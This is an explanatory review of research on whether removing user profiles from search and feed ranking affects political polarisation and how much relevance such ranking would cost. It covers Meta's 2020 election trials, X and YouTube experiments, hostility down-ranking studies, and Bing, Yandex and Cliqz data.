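If Epstein and Robertson had shown the pro-Gillard ranking to both slanted groups, both would probably have ended up with about 70% for Gillard. As with the slanted list in the toy model, both groups would have moved towards whatever the ranking favoured, without moving apart.

Bias is easier to detect when users share one ranking. Epstein and Robertson worry that customised rankings could look fair to a regulator but be heavily biased for selected voters. An engine that ignores user profiles cannot target individuals this way, so an auditor sees roughly what voters in the same place see.

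Errors, like slant, can enter results through the search terms even when the engine doesn't profile users. If someone searches for "engineered famine", the engine can return only the pages that exist. Aslett and colleagues found no significant evidence that low-quality results misled people more when the false story suited their politics. A data void could therefore leave both political camps worse informed without changing factual polarisation.

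None of this shows how a shared ranking would affect people who already disagree strongly. Epstein's group recruited undecided voters and people without firm opinions, so the experiments mostly show how such people pick a side. Epstein and Li presume that others would be hard to influence. For committed partisans, the order of results may matter less than which engine they choose. In Epstein's monitoring of the Californian districts, Yahoo and Bing showed links to deeply conservative sites such as Breitbart more often than Google did. If conservatives and liberals settled on different engines, each group could see results with a different slant even if no engine kept profiles.

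## What happened when experiments took personal ranking away?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly assigned people to personalised or non-personalised search and then measured how polarised they were, although some titles suggest otherwise. Matter's *Web Search Personalization and Political Polarization* describes a randomised field experiment, but its subjects were several hundred bots, so it could not measure changes in people's opinions. Cho and colleagues did measure polarisation in people in *Do search algorithms endanger democracy?* (2020), but they tested videos that YouTube recommended, not web results. Rönnback and colleagues scored only the credibility and slant of the sources that engines returned, and accept that polarisation is far more complex than that.

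Other experiments changed something besides the user profile. Leung and Urminsky broadened the search results. In an experiment described in a later section, researchers studying competition between search engines paid people to switch.

The nearest evidence comes from social media and video, where researchers have removed or altered the ranking for tens of thousands of people.

### Facebook and Instagram in order of time

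The simplest way to take personal ranking out of a social media feed is to show the newest posts first. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this for randomly chosen volunteers around the 2020 US presidential election, while the others kept the usual algorithm. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

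A chronological feed ignores the user profile but still differs from person to person, because it shows posts from the friends, pages and groups each person has chosen. Profile-free search results also differ, because people choose their own queries.

With the new feed, people spent much less time on both platforms and saw a different mix of posts. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of what people saw, and posts from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%, while moderate and mixed sources gained. The share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, and the share of uncivil content fell by almost half.

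None of this had a detectable effect on ideological or affective polarisation, or on political knowledge, over the three months. The samples were large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance between one person's score and the average). This rules out a large effect in that period, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed.

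Another experiment in the same project tested the filter bubble more directly. For three months, Facebook showed some users about a third less content from friends, groups and pages that shared their politics. Iyer reports no measurable effect on eight attitudes chosen in advance, including ideological extremity and affective polarisation. But the replacement content came largely from sources that were neither like-minded nor opposed, so these users saw little more from the other side. A third experiment removed reshared posts, which did not change polarisation either and reduced users' knowledge of the news.

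Germano and colleagues' objections apply to all three trials, which were short and left everyone else on the ordinary algorithm.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta, which owns both platforms, made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's algorithm during that time to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which altered the feed they used as their baseline.

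Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% from the 3 November election onwards. Guess and colleagues had found that such content took up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. If the emergency changes had been in force throughout the experiment, the algorithmic feed's normal share would have been 0.591 / 0.76, or 0.78, of the chronological feed's, making it 22% smaller instead of 41%. The true figure is probably between the two, because the drop began more than a month into the experiment. This is only a rough guide, since the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

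Bagchi and colleagues did not reanalyse participants' attitudes, so the finding on polarisation still holds for the feed Facebook ran that autumn, but it is weaker evidence about the feed in ordinary times. If the comparison group saw less misinformation than usual, the trial may have understated what people would gain by leaving the normal feed.

The researchers could not control this, because Meta ran the system they were studying. According to Princeton SPIA, Meta could refuse a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds and could not censor findings. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

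### Turning X's algorithm on as well as off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran their trial without the platform's help. X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, which reorders posts and adds some from accounts the user does not follow. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching in either direction.

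The table gives the change in the share of people in each category, compared with people who stayed where they were. None of the changes in the last column is statistically significant.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
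| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

Turning the algorithm on moved opinions to the right, and turning it off did not move them back. Neither switch changed a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation by as much as 0.01 standard deviations.

Gauthier and colleagues traced the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many from news organisations. People who were new to the algorithm started following conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had moved to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed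 off it. Turning the algorithm off didn't change which accounts its long-term users already followed.

This is the best evidence so far on the fourth link in the argument for non-personalised search, that removing personal ranking undoes its effects. On X, removing it did not undo them, at least within seven weeks. But the people who had chosen the chronological feed before the trial may already have been different. They were older and more educated on average. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. Only about 1,200 people started on the chronological feed, too few to test reliably who moved.

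The shift also differed somewhat from what Pariser feared. The algorithm gave conservative posts a larger share of the political content seen by Democrats (9.3% against 5.4%) and by Republicans and Independents (54.2% against 52.4%). In that respect it was more like one slanted list for everybody, although it also favoured activists from each user's own side. Opinions changed mainly among Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' opinions barely changed. If that pattern is real, the algorithm widened the gap between the parties on policy without making them dislike each other more.

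Results like these may also depend on the period studied. In a simulation reported in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), switching to a chronological feed raised engagement in about a third of the months.

### Slanted videos and partisan home pages

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos and recommendations. They ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans, on gun control and the minimum wage. In the first three, participants watched an opening video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. For some participants, two of the four recommendations agreed with the video they had just watched and two disagreed. For the others, three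 agreed and one disagreed. Liberals and conservatives always started with a video from their own side.

Compared with balanced recommendations, slanted ones raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Slanted recommendations hardly changed people's opinions. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, most differences were indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. The two exceptions came from one minimum-wage experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who began with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The researchers found no consistent effect on affective polarisation.

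In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than sequences that stayed the same.

One result does support balanced recommendations. When the recommendations that followed were slanted, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. With balanced recommendations, the opening video made no discernible difference. This suggests that a balanced list can weaken the influence of whatever comes first.

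Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, which is long for an experiment on persuasion but short next to years of watching YouTube. The recommendations depended on the last video rather than a user profile, so the trial compared slanted lists with balanced ones and did not test personalised ranking against a shared list. Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from longer exposure or on small, susceptible groups.

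A much longer field experiment in 2018 changed where people began their browsing. In *The consequences of online partisan media* (2021), Guess, Barberá, Munzert and Yang report on 1,037 Americans they studied around the midterm elections. They asked a third to make Fox News their browser's home page for a month and another third to do the same with the left-leaning HuffPost, and left the rest alone. Participants also signed up for newsletters, and the researchers tracked about 19 million of their web visits.

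The new home pages had a lasting effect on people's browsing but added little time on the sites. People in the study had been spending less than 34 minutes a week on news sites, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Partisan media sites may not sway opinions, but erode trust in mainstream* (2021). In the first week, the Fox News group spent about two extra minutes a day on Fox News, and the HuffPost group spent less than one extra minute a day on HuffPost. Eight weeks after the start, the Fox News group was still making 3.7 more visits a day.

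After adjusting for the number of outcomes they tested, the researchers found little evidence of effects on opinions or on feelings towards the parties, though the HuffPost group's views on immigration became somewhat more liberal. Trust in the mainstream press fell in both groups, and the drop was still detectable a year later. Yang argued that this could increase polarisation later, because people who distrust mainstream news are less receptive to information that challenges them. Changing a default can therefore affect where people get their news for months, and their trust in the press for longer, without measurably increasing polarisation.

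### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Researchers have had more success by leaving personal ranking on and changing which posts it favours. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on 1,256 X users during the 2024 election campaign. They reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published the study in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their algorithmic feed and sent it to a language model. The model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile.

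The trial lasted ten days, and the first three were used only to record normal behaviour. For the next seven days, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. Each group had its own control group.

| Treatment | People (with controls) | Hostile posts seen | Warmth towards the other party, 0 to 100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
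| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | −91.2% | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | 529 | +23.1% | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

The two experiments had effects of similar size in opposite directions, so they support each other. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes with about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarisation in the United States. However, the confidence intervals almost reach zero, so the true effects could be very small. People also felt less angry and sad while reading the calmer feed, but this difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Nobody checked whether the extra warmth lasted longer.

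In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer trial. Its results support the idea, but the effects were modest. For six months around the 2024 election, they tested changes to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans. A control group kept the normal ranking, and the rest got one of five alternatives. One moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another also moved insults and outrage down. The third added news from credible and politically varied outlets, the fourth replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties, and the fifth showed posts that defied stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.

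Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. Two of the rankings had significant effects on their own. Ranking outrage lower and constructive posts higher reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations, and adding news reduced it by 0.044. Trust in other people rose a little. The researchers found no effect on empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news.

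The overall result was significant at the 5% level, a fairly lenient standard for a study with ten main outcomes. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups. The extension could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the effect might be larger if a platform made the change itself. Complaints might also increase, because participants reported slightly worse experiences, especially those who got extra news or posts that broke stereotypes.

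### Removing the profile and removing the hostility are different treatments

The table compares the trials that changed a ranking. The trials that reduced affective polarisation kept the platforms' personal ranking and altered its output.

| Trial | Change | Did a user profile still affect the ranking? | Length of treatment | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Newest posts first on Facebook and Instagram | No | 3 months | No detectable change |
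| Gauthier and colleagues | Newest posts first on X | No | 7 weeks | No detectable change |
| Liu and colleagues | Balanced videos instead of slanted ones | Not in either group | 23 minutes | No consistent change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down | Yes | 7 days | Other party rated 2.1 points warmer |
| Stray and colleagues | Constructive posts or news moved up or added | Yes | 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 points smaller |

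Piccardi and colleagues distinguish between two theories of how feeds polarise people. In Pariser's theory, the algorithm learns what users agree with and shows them more of it. In the other, the harm comes from reading hostile material, whether or not it suits the reader. The trials fit the second theory better. One of the two rankings that worked for Stray and colleagues even added personalisation, by matching the extra news to each user's interests.

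But the contrast is less sharp than it looks in the last column. The average effect that Stray and colleagues found, 0.027 standard deviations, is slightly smaller than the Facebook and Instagram trial was designed to detect. A chronological feed could have reduced polarisation by the same amount without Guess and colleagues detecting it.

The chronological feed also changed several things at once. It cut uncivil posts by almost half, which should have helped, but these had made up only about 3% of what Facebook users saw. On X, by contrast, hostile political posts made up 10.6% of the feeds that Piccardi and colleagues altered. The chronological feed also showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, which may have offset some of the benefit.

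Showing people more from the other side isn't a reliable substitute. Piccardi and colleagues note that polarisation fell in one field experiment that did this and rose in another. Models with a backfire effect predict the rise.

### How much of this carries over to search?

Removing profiling from a search engine changes less than making a feed chronological, because the engine still ranks pages by relevance and reputation. A chronological feed removes both profiling and quality signals, so the rise in untrustworthy content on Facebook is no reason to expect the same from DuckDuckGo. A chronological feed also changes most of what a person sees, whereas profiling changed only a small part of Google's results in the audits. If the larger change had no detectable effect on polarisation in three months, the smaller one is unlikely to have a big effect.

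People also get much less politics from search. The X users in the Piccardi trial saw an average of 158 posts a day, about a third of them political, and the researchers had excluded people whose feeds contained little politics. Searches are short, and most are not about politics. A search page shows titles and summaries of pages on the subject searched for, so it probably contains few of the insults and threats that made users more hostile on X, and there would be less of that content to remove.

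Search could influence people more than a feed does, because someone who searches has a question and may not have settled on an answer, while posts in a feed arrive whether or not the reader wants them. In Epstein's experiments, a few minutes with a slanted ranking changed the votes of many undecided people, and Leung and Urminsky changed beliefs with a single search. The feed trials mostly tested feelings about parties and broad political attitudes, which are hard to shift during an election campaign. They therefore provide little evidence on whether non-personalised search would bring people closer on a specific fact they had just looked up.

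The X trial also raises the possibility that non-personalised search is better at preventing polarisation than at reversing it. Search engines have no direct equivalent of the list of followed accounts, but people acquire favourite sites, bookmarks and newsletters, which would outlast a switch to DuckDuckGo. Someone who has never used a personalised engine has no such habits to undo. This is speculation by analogy, and the audits found little political tailoring, so any such effect would probably be weak.

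The hostility trials suggest a method that a search engine could use without profiling. Piccardi's extension moved hostile posts down by analysing the posts, and it needed no information about the reader. An engine could score pages in the same way and give everyone the same calmer ranking. The benefit would be limited by how often hostile pages reach the first page of results, and the engine's operator would have to decide what counts as hostile, which is itself a political judgement.

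### What a direct trial would need

A rough calculation helps explain why nobody has run the missing trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% level, a trial with two equal groups needs about this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.03 takes about 17,400 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.01, a plausible guess for search if feeds produce 0.03 or less, takes about 157,000. Researchers can reduce these numbers by surveying people before and after. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.8, the numbers fall by 64%, to about 6,300 and 56,000. Recruiting 56,000 people per group would still be difficult without help from a search company.

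A cheaper trial could focus on factual polarisation. Researchers could recruit people who disagree about a question, let them search for answers in their own words over several weeks, and compare their beliefs before and after. The shared-query experiment on caffeine detected a small difference with 751 people, but the effect might be smaller on a political subject.

An experiment could combine two existing extensions to show half of the participants private-window results for all their searches, although Google might still recognise some participants. The extension from Robertson and colleagues' audit could collect private-window results. Piccardi's extension replaced a live feed, adding a delay of about three seconds when the feed first opened, and 74% of participants said they noticed no impact on their experience.

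Such a trial should also vary something besides the profile, such as how broad the results are. D'Ignazi and colleagues note that their experiment would have needed four groups, one for each combination, to separate personalisation from the reward for likes and shares. The same design in search would show whether dropping the profile adds anything once the results are broad. The trial should include people with new accounts as well as people with long histories, because on X the effect appeared only among those who had not been using the algorithm.

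## What does ranking without profiles cost in relevance?

The audits and the feed trials suggest that removing profiles from search would do little to bring people's views together, so even a modest loss of quality could outweigh the benefit. Personal ranking does improve results, which is the usual argument for it, but the measured gain is small, and most of it seems to come from helping people get back to pages they have already used. When a small private engine gives poor results, the lack of a profile is probably not the main reason.

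### Three kinds of data

Search engines learn from three kinds of user data, and an engine that stops profiling users has to give up only one of them.

| Data | Example | What a profile-free engine does with it |
|---|---|---|
| One person's history | This person often reads about snakes | Gives it up |
| Pooled clicks | Most people who search for "python" choose the programming language's website | Can use it, but a small engine has little of it |
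| Contextual signals | The request is in French and comes from a phone in Lyon | Usually keeps them |

Pooled clicks need only a running count of how often people chose each page for each query.

Losing contextual signals such as language and location would probably reduce relevance most, but profile-free engines usually keep them. Google (2011) gave the examples of a search in French that returns pages in Swahili, and a search for pizza that returns a parlour on the other side of the country.

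### How much a profile could add

Researchers score a ranking by how high it places the pages people want. One common measure, mean reciprocal rank, gives a search 1 point if the wanted page comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/3 if it comes third, then averages the scores over all searches.

Suppose 70% of people who search for "python" want the programming language and 30% want the snake, and a search scores 1 if the page they want is first and 1/2 if it is second. The best single list puts the language first and the snake second, so it scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.85 on average. A perfect profile would put the right page first for everybody and score 1.0. A profile that put the wrong page first one time in ten would score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.95.

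More generally, if a share m of people want the less common meaning and the profile guesses wrong for a share e, then:

gain from personalisation = (m − e) / 2

A profile helps only if it is wrong less often than the single list. If just 5% of people wanted the snake, the same profile would lower the score from 0.975 to 0.95. For a query such as "BBC", where nearly everyone wants the broadcaster's site, m is close to zero and a profile has almost nothing to improve. An engine therefore does best to personalise only some queries.

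The loss is also easy to fix. With the single list, three people in ten have to look one line further down, and they can avoid that by typing "python snake".

The studies below use three related measures. Precision at one is the share of searches in which the top result is relevant, or 0.7 for the single "python" list. Mean average precision works like mean reciprocal rank when only one page is relevant, but also handles searches with several. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) allows for degrees of relevance and reduces the score less for low positions than mean reciprocal rank does, so a single relevant page in second place scores 0.63 instead of 0.5.

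### What researchers have measured

In *Modeling the Impact of Short- and Long-Term Behavior on Search Personalization* (2012), Bennett, White and colleagues, all at Microsoft, used eight weeks of Bing's logs from 2011. They trained a model to re-order the top ten results for about 155,000 regular users and compared its ranking with Bing's own, without other personalisation. They counted a clicked result as relevant if the user made no other click for at least 30 seconds, or if the click was the last of the session. A session ended after 30 minutes without activity.

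The model changed the measured quality of results for only 5.4% of queries when it used the current session alone, and for 9.1% when it used the session and up to six weeks of history. For the queries that session data affected, average precision rose by more than 4 points out of 100. Averaged over all queries, the gain was about 0.2 points.

Older history helped most with the first query of a session, when people tend to type short, ambiguous words. Among the queries that personalisation affected, data from the current session became more informative than older history around the third or fourth query.

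Yoganarasimhan (2020), in *Search Personalization Using Machine Learning*, found larger gains in 27 days of 2011 logs from the Russian search engine Yandex, covering 5.7 million users. A model with 293 inputs re-ordered the first page of results, and Yoganarasimhan measured how far clicked pages were from their ideal positions. Personalisation reduced this distance by 9.43%. It also raised clicks on the top result by 3.5%, which may mean percentage points, since the paper plots it as a difference between two click rates. NDCG rose from 0.794 to 0.812.

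The benefit varied a good deal between people and queries.

| Searches | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| All searches in the test | 9.4% |
| The person had made at most 10 earlier searches | 6.7% |
| The person had made at least 50 earlier searches | over 11% |
| The person had made at least 100 earlier searches | nearly 12.5% |
| Earlier users had clicked on ten or more different pages for the query | over 18% |
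| Earlier clicks for the query were, on average, in sixth place or lower | over 22% |

The last two rows are consistent with the "python" calculation. A profile helps most when people want different results for the same query, or when the shared ranking is poor.

These figures probably overstate what an ordinary user would lose without a profile. Before releasing the data, Yandex removed sessions that contained its most popular queries, which would have included many like "BBC". The test also left out searches without a click on a relevant page. Part of the gain came from pooled clicks, which an engine can use without profiles. Yoganarasimhan's model lost a third of its improvement without the pooled data and just over half without the personal history. Nobody tested the new rankings on real users, who might have clicked differently.

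Sepliarskaia, Radlinski and de Rijke, in *Simple Personalized Search Based on Long-Term Behavioral Signals*, used the same Yandex data to compare personal models with one that learned only from everyone's clicks. The table gives precision at one, averaged over their seven test days. The last column covers searches whose results included exactly one page the person had clicked on before.

| Ranking | All searches | Pages with a result clicked before |
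|---|---|---|
| Yandex's original order | 59.1% | 76.9% |
| Model using pooled clicks only | 59.7% | 79.1% |
| Their personal model | 60.6% | 84.3% |

Across searches of all kinds, the personal model put a relevant result first in about 1.5 more of every hundred searches than Yandex did. The pooled model achieved about a third of that gain without profiles. For people with no search history, the pooled model did slightly better than the personal one.

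The personal model gained 7.4 points on results pages with a familiar link, which made up 13.8% of the total. That gain accounts for roughly 70% of its advantage over Yandex's order. A simple rule that moved the previously clicked page to the top did almost as well, at 83.0%, and beat the much more complex model that had won Yandex's own competition. So the profile mostly helped people find a page again.

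### What Google has said about its own tests

Google has played down the benefits of personalisation too. In 2018, it told CNBC that it did "very little" personalisation in search, according to Search Engine Land's *Google admits it's using very limited personalization in search results*. Google said that it used only the person's location and previous search, and that testing had shown that anything further rarely improved results. Sullivan repeated in 2021 that personalisation in ranking was "extremely light" and "fairly rare", Search Engine Roundtable reported.

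The emails in Gomes and Sullivan (2023), which became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google, include a draft blog post from November 2018. The draft states that Google never personalises the "Top Stories" news box and rarely personalises the ranking below it, because the query, "by far the most powerful signal", is usually enough. Its examples of personalisation are minor, such as placing a video service slightly higher for people who use it often, or moving cinema times up for someone who has already watched the film's trailer.

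Google had a reason to say this publicly, because the draft was meant to counter the filter bubble story, but the private emails support the same conclusion. Sullivan suggested deleting people's search history automatically after 6 to 18 months to show that Google did not depend on it. He thought the real value of search history was in helping people remember what they had searched for and visited, which the Yandex data also suggest.

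The statements may not describe Google today. The 2018 draft says Google does not personalise results by any kind of demographic profile, but Google's current settings page lists age and gender among the data it can use. If Google's personalisation has become more useful since then, the studies above, which rely on data from 2011, would understate how much relevance is lost without it.

### Do clicks measure relevance or familiarity?

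All the gains above were measured using clicks, and people click for reasons other than relevance, such as a result's position. *An engine not a camera* (2024) therefore rearranged Google's results to see how much the arrangement changed where people clicked. Bennett and Yoganarasimhan both tried to filter out careless clicks by counting how long people stayed on a page.

Time spent on a page is a weaker guide to relevance for political queries, because people may linger on an article that pleases them. Suppose half of the people who search for "gun control" always click on a conservative page and half on a liberal one. The best single list scores 0.75, while a profile that puts each person's own side first scores 1.0. By this measure, a perfect filter bubble improves the ranking by 0.25, more than a perfect profile could achieve for "python".

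The split would be less neat in real search engines, but the problem exists there too. Yoganarasimhan's model lost an eighth of its gain when it could not use information about which sites results came from, which the paper attributes to people preferring sites they trust. Robertson and colleagues found that strong Republicans chose more right-leaning sites than independents did. An engine that trained its ranking on such clicks would rank those sites higher for those users, and its own measurements would show that the results had become more relevant.

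People may have good reasons to click on a familiar source. They may return to a newspaper because it has been accurate, or want to find last week's article on immigration again. Researchers cannot distinguish these reasons from a search for reassurance by counting clicks alone, so studies that count clicks cannot show how much people who want to be well informed about politics lose when ranking is not personalised.

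Asking people directly gives a different result. Leung and Urminsky's participants rated broadened results about as useful as the usual ones, though the topics were mild. Outsiders can also judge results without knowing which engine produced them. They cannot know what the original searcher had in mind, but they have no reason to favour the searcher's usual sites.

### Cliqz and the problem of rare queries

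In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) had outside judges compare results from Google, Bing and Cliqz, a privacy-oriented Munich engine with its own index. The researchers requested non-personalised results from all three, so profiles could not explain any difference in quality.

Cliqz learned from pooled, anonymised records of what people searched for on any engine and which results they chose, collected through its browser and a Firefox add-on. The study's supplement, *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?*, explains that a search for "Lady Gaga best hits" could also draw on clicks from similar searches, such as "Lady Gaga hits".

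In April 2020, the researchers sorted a week of these German searches by popularity.

| Distinct queries | Average searches per week | Share of all searches |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Rarest 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

The queries in the bottom two rows, which Klein and colleagues call rare, together made up 74% of searches. Two research assistants and 563 online workers rated the top five results for 493 queries on a seven-point scale.

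For the queries in the top three rows, Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, Google's ratings fell slightly and Cliqz's fell a lot. Overall, Google came first, Bing second and Cliqz a clear third.

To find out whether data explained this, Cliqz reran the same algorithm with different amounts of click data, from 0.1% to 100% of what it had. A page with ten recorded clicks kept five at the 50% level, one at 10% and none at 1%. Results for popular queries reached their best quality with about 20% of the data, while results for rare queries were still improving at 100%. Cliqz found nothing for 250 of the 493 queries with 1% of its data, and for 16 with all of it. Google and Bing returned results for every query.

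This is good evidence that pooled clicks improve results, because nothing else changed. But Google may also have a better algorithm and index, so clicks may not explain the whole gap. Klein and colleagues leave open whether Cliqz could have caught up with Google if it had had more data. Cliqz announced its closure two days after the experiment, before it could try.

The 74% figure may overstate how many searches are rare for a large engine, because a query that appeared once a week among Cliqz's users could be common among Google's far more numerous users. In Bing's American logs, 38.7% of searches were for queries that people had typed fewer than 100 times in a year. But the Cliqz figure is the relevant one for a small engine, which has to rely on its own data.

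Even for the most popular queries, Cliqz's top five links matched only about 65% of Google's, although judges liked the two lists equally. Different lists can therefore be equally relevant, which gives an engine some room to vary the sources it shows on a political subject without making its results worse, whether or not it keeps profiles.

### Where the real cost lies

The Cliqz study suggests that a search engine loses more relevance by being small than by not profiling its users. A large engine could drop every profile and still keep its counts of what people click on, but a small engine would be short of clicks even if it profiled every user.

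Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated how much additional click data would improve the results of Bing, which is much larger than Cliqz. They followed about 44,000 new search terms through Bing's logs for a year and looked at whether people clicked on the top result more often after the engine changed it. Each doubling of past searches added a roughly equal amount to the click rate. Going from 300 to 1,900 searches, for example, added about 1.5 percentage points. They calculated that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches in which people click on the top result from 23.5% to 24.8%.

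That is a small gain, and Allcott and colleagues call the estimate speculative. They assume that more data improves clicks only by changing which results appear and in what order, and had to extrapolate from new queries to well-established ones.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if each doubling of data matters about equally. An engine with a tenth of Google's data is just over three doublings behind, while one with a thousandth is about ten behind. The formula also applies only to queries for which an engine already has some results, so it would not account for the searches for which Cliqz found nothing.

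Startpage passes on Google's results and DuckDuckGo takes most of its links from Bing, so their users still benefit from the clicks of Google's and Bing's much larger user bases. Mojeek, with its own index, is more exposed to the problem Cliqz had. None of these studies tested Mojeek, so this is an inference from its size.

Poor results on rare queries could affect factual polarisation as well as convenience. The odd phrases used in false stories, such as "engineered famine", are rare queries, and an engine with little click data may struggle to find reliable pages for them. This may partly explain why hostile wording raised the share of disinformation sites much more on Mojeek than on Google, though Rönnback and colleagues did not test that explanation.

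Personal history and pooled clicks may not be so separate. Klein and colleagues cite a study of Yahoo by Schaefer and Sapi (2023), which found that an engine learns faster from its users' clicks when it can also track individuals. If that holds generally, dropping profiles would also make pooled data somewhat less useful, and relevance would fall by more than the gains from personal history suggest. The Cliqz experiment could not detect this effect because it had no personal data to remove.

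Sharing data between companies could reduce the loss in relevance without any new profiles. European Union law already gives other search engines the right to ask the largest ones for data on what people search for and click on. Klein and colleagues think data sharing is probably necessary for competition but not sufficient. Allcott and colleagues expect data sharing alone to have almost no effect on market shares, partly because most people would never notice that a rival had improved. People may not react much to worse results either. In an experiment covered in the next section, reversing the order of Bing's results did not detectably change how many people used it.

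### Keeping some of the benefit without a profile on the server

An engine can recover part of the lost relevance by using data from the current session and then discarding it. In 2011, Google gave the example of someone who searches for "card game" and then for "Dominion", which is both a card game and a power company. Bennett and colleagues found that, by the fifth query of a session, session data accounted for about half of the gains from personalisation.

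Yoganarasimhan found much less benefit from session data. Removing it from the Yandex model reduced the improvement by only 4%, but 60% of the Yandex sessions consisted of a single query, so there was usually no session to learn from. The model still had the person's long-term history, which could make up for some of the loss. Session context therefore helps people who search repeatedly on one subject, but doesn't help with a single ambiguous query.

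It also briefly brings back a little of the risk that non-personalised ranking is supposed to remove. The audits found that the effect of Google's version faded after about ten minutes.

A second approach is to keep the history on the user's own device. The engine would send everyone the same ten results, and the browser would re-order them without telling the engine how. The simple model that Sepliarskaia and colleagues tested shows how this could work, although they did not design it for privacy:

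score = (page's appeal for this query) × (chance that people look at this position) × (page's appeal to this person)

The engine could calculate the first two parts from pooled clicks. Only the third is personal, and a browser could store it. Suppose the shared parts give one page 0.60 and another 0.50, and each is multiplied by a personal score. If the person has never visited either page, both get a personal score of 0.5, and the first stays ahead, 0.30 to 0.25. If the person has used the second page and the browser gives it 0.7, the second page moves ahead, 0.35 to 0.30. Since moving previously clicked pages to the top produced most of the gain in the Yandex data, even a basic browser history might be enough.

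This would protect privacy, but the ranking would still be personalised. Two people with different browsing histories would again see different results, including on political subjects. Researchers would also find it harder to detect any slant, because the differences would arise on millions of separate devices instead of on the engine's servers. The browser could limit these differences by moving up only the exact pages a person had visited, not other pages from the same site. People could then find an old article again without everything else from its publisher also ranking higher.

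In the 2018 emails, Sullivan raised the idea of a private Google that recorded nothing, perhaps for $10 a month, to win over people who would otherwise choose DuckDuckGo. Its users would have given up only their personal history and would still have benefited from the clicks of everyone on the ordinary version. This depends on enough other people letting the engine count their clicks. If everybody moved to the private version, the engine would need an anonymous way to count clicks, as Cliqz did.

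Engines can also let people state their preferences, much as Google did in its 2004 test. A user could choose to see more from certain news sites, or less from others, without the engine needing to infer anything from clicks. Unlike a profile that builds up unnoticed, the choice would be visible and easy to undo.

Such a setting would not necessarily make people's reading more balanced. People already open more partisan news than Google shows them, so some would probably use the setting to get more of it, though others could use it to hear from the other side. The effect on polarisation would depend on how many people did each. A default that mixed sources would probably influence more people than the setting, since many never change their settings.

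## What do profile-free engines show on political topics, and whom do they reach?

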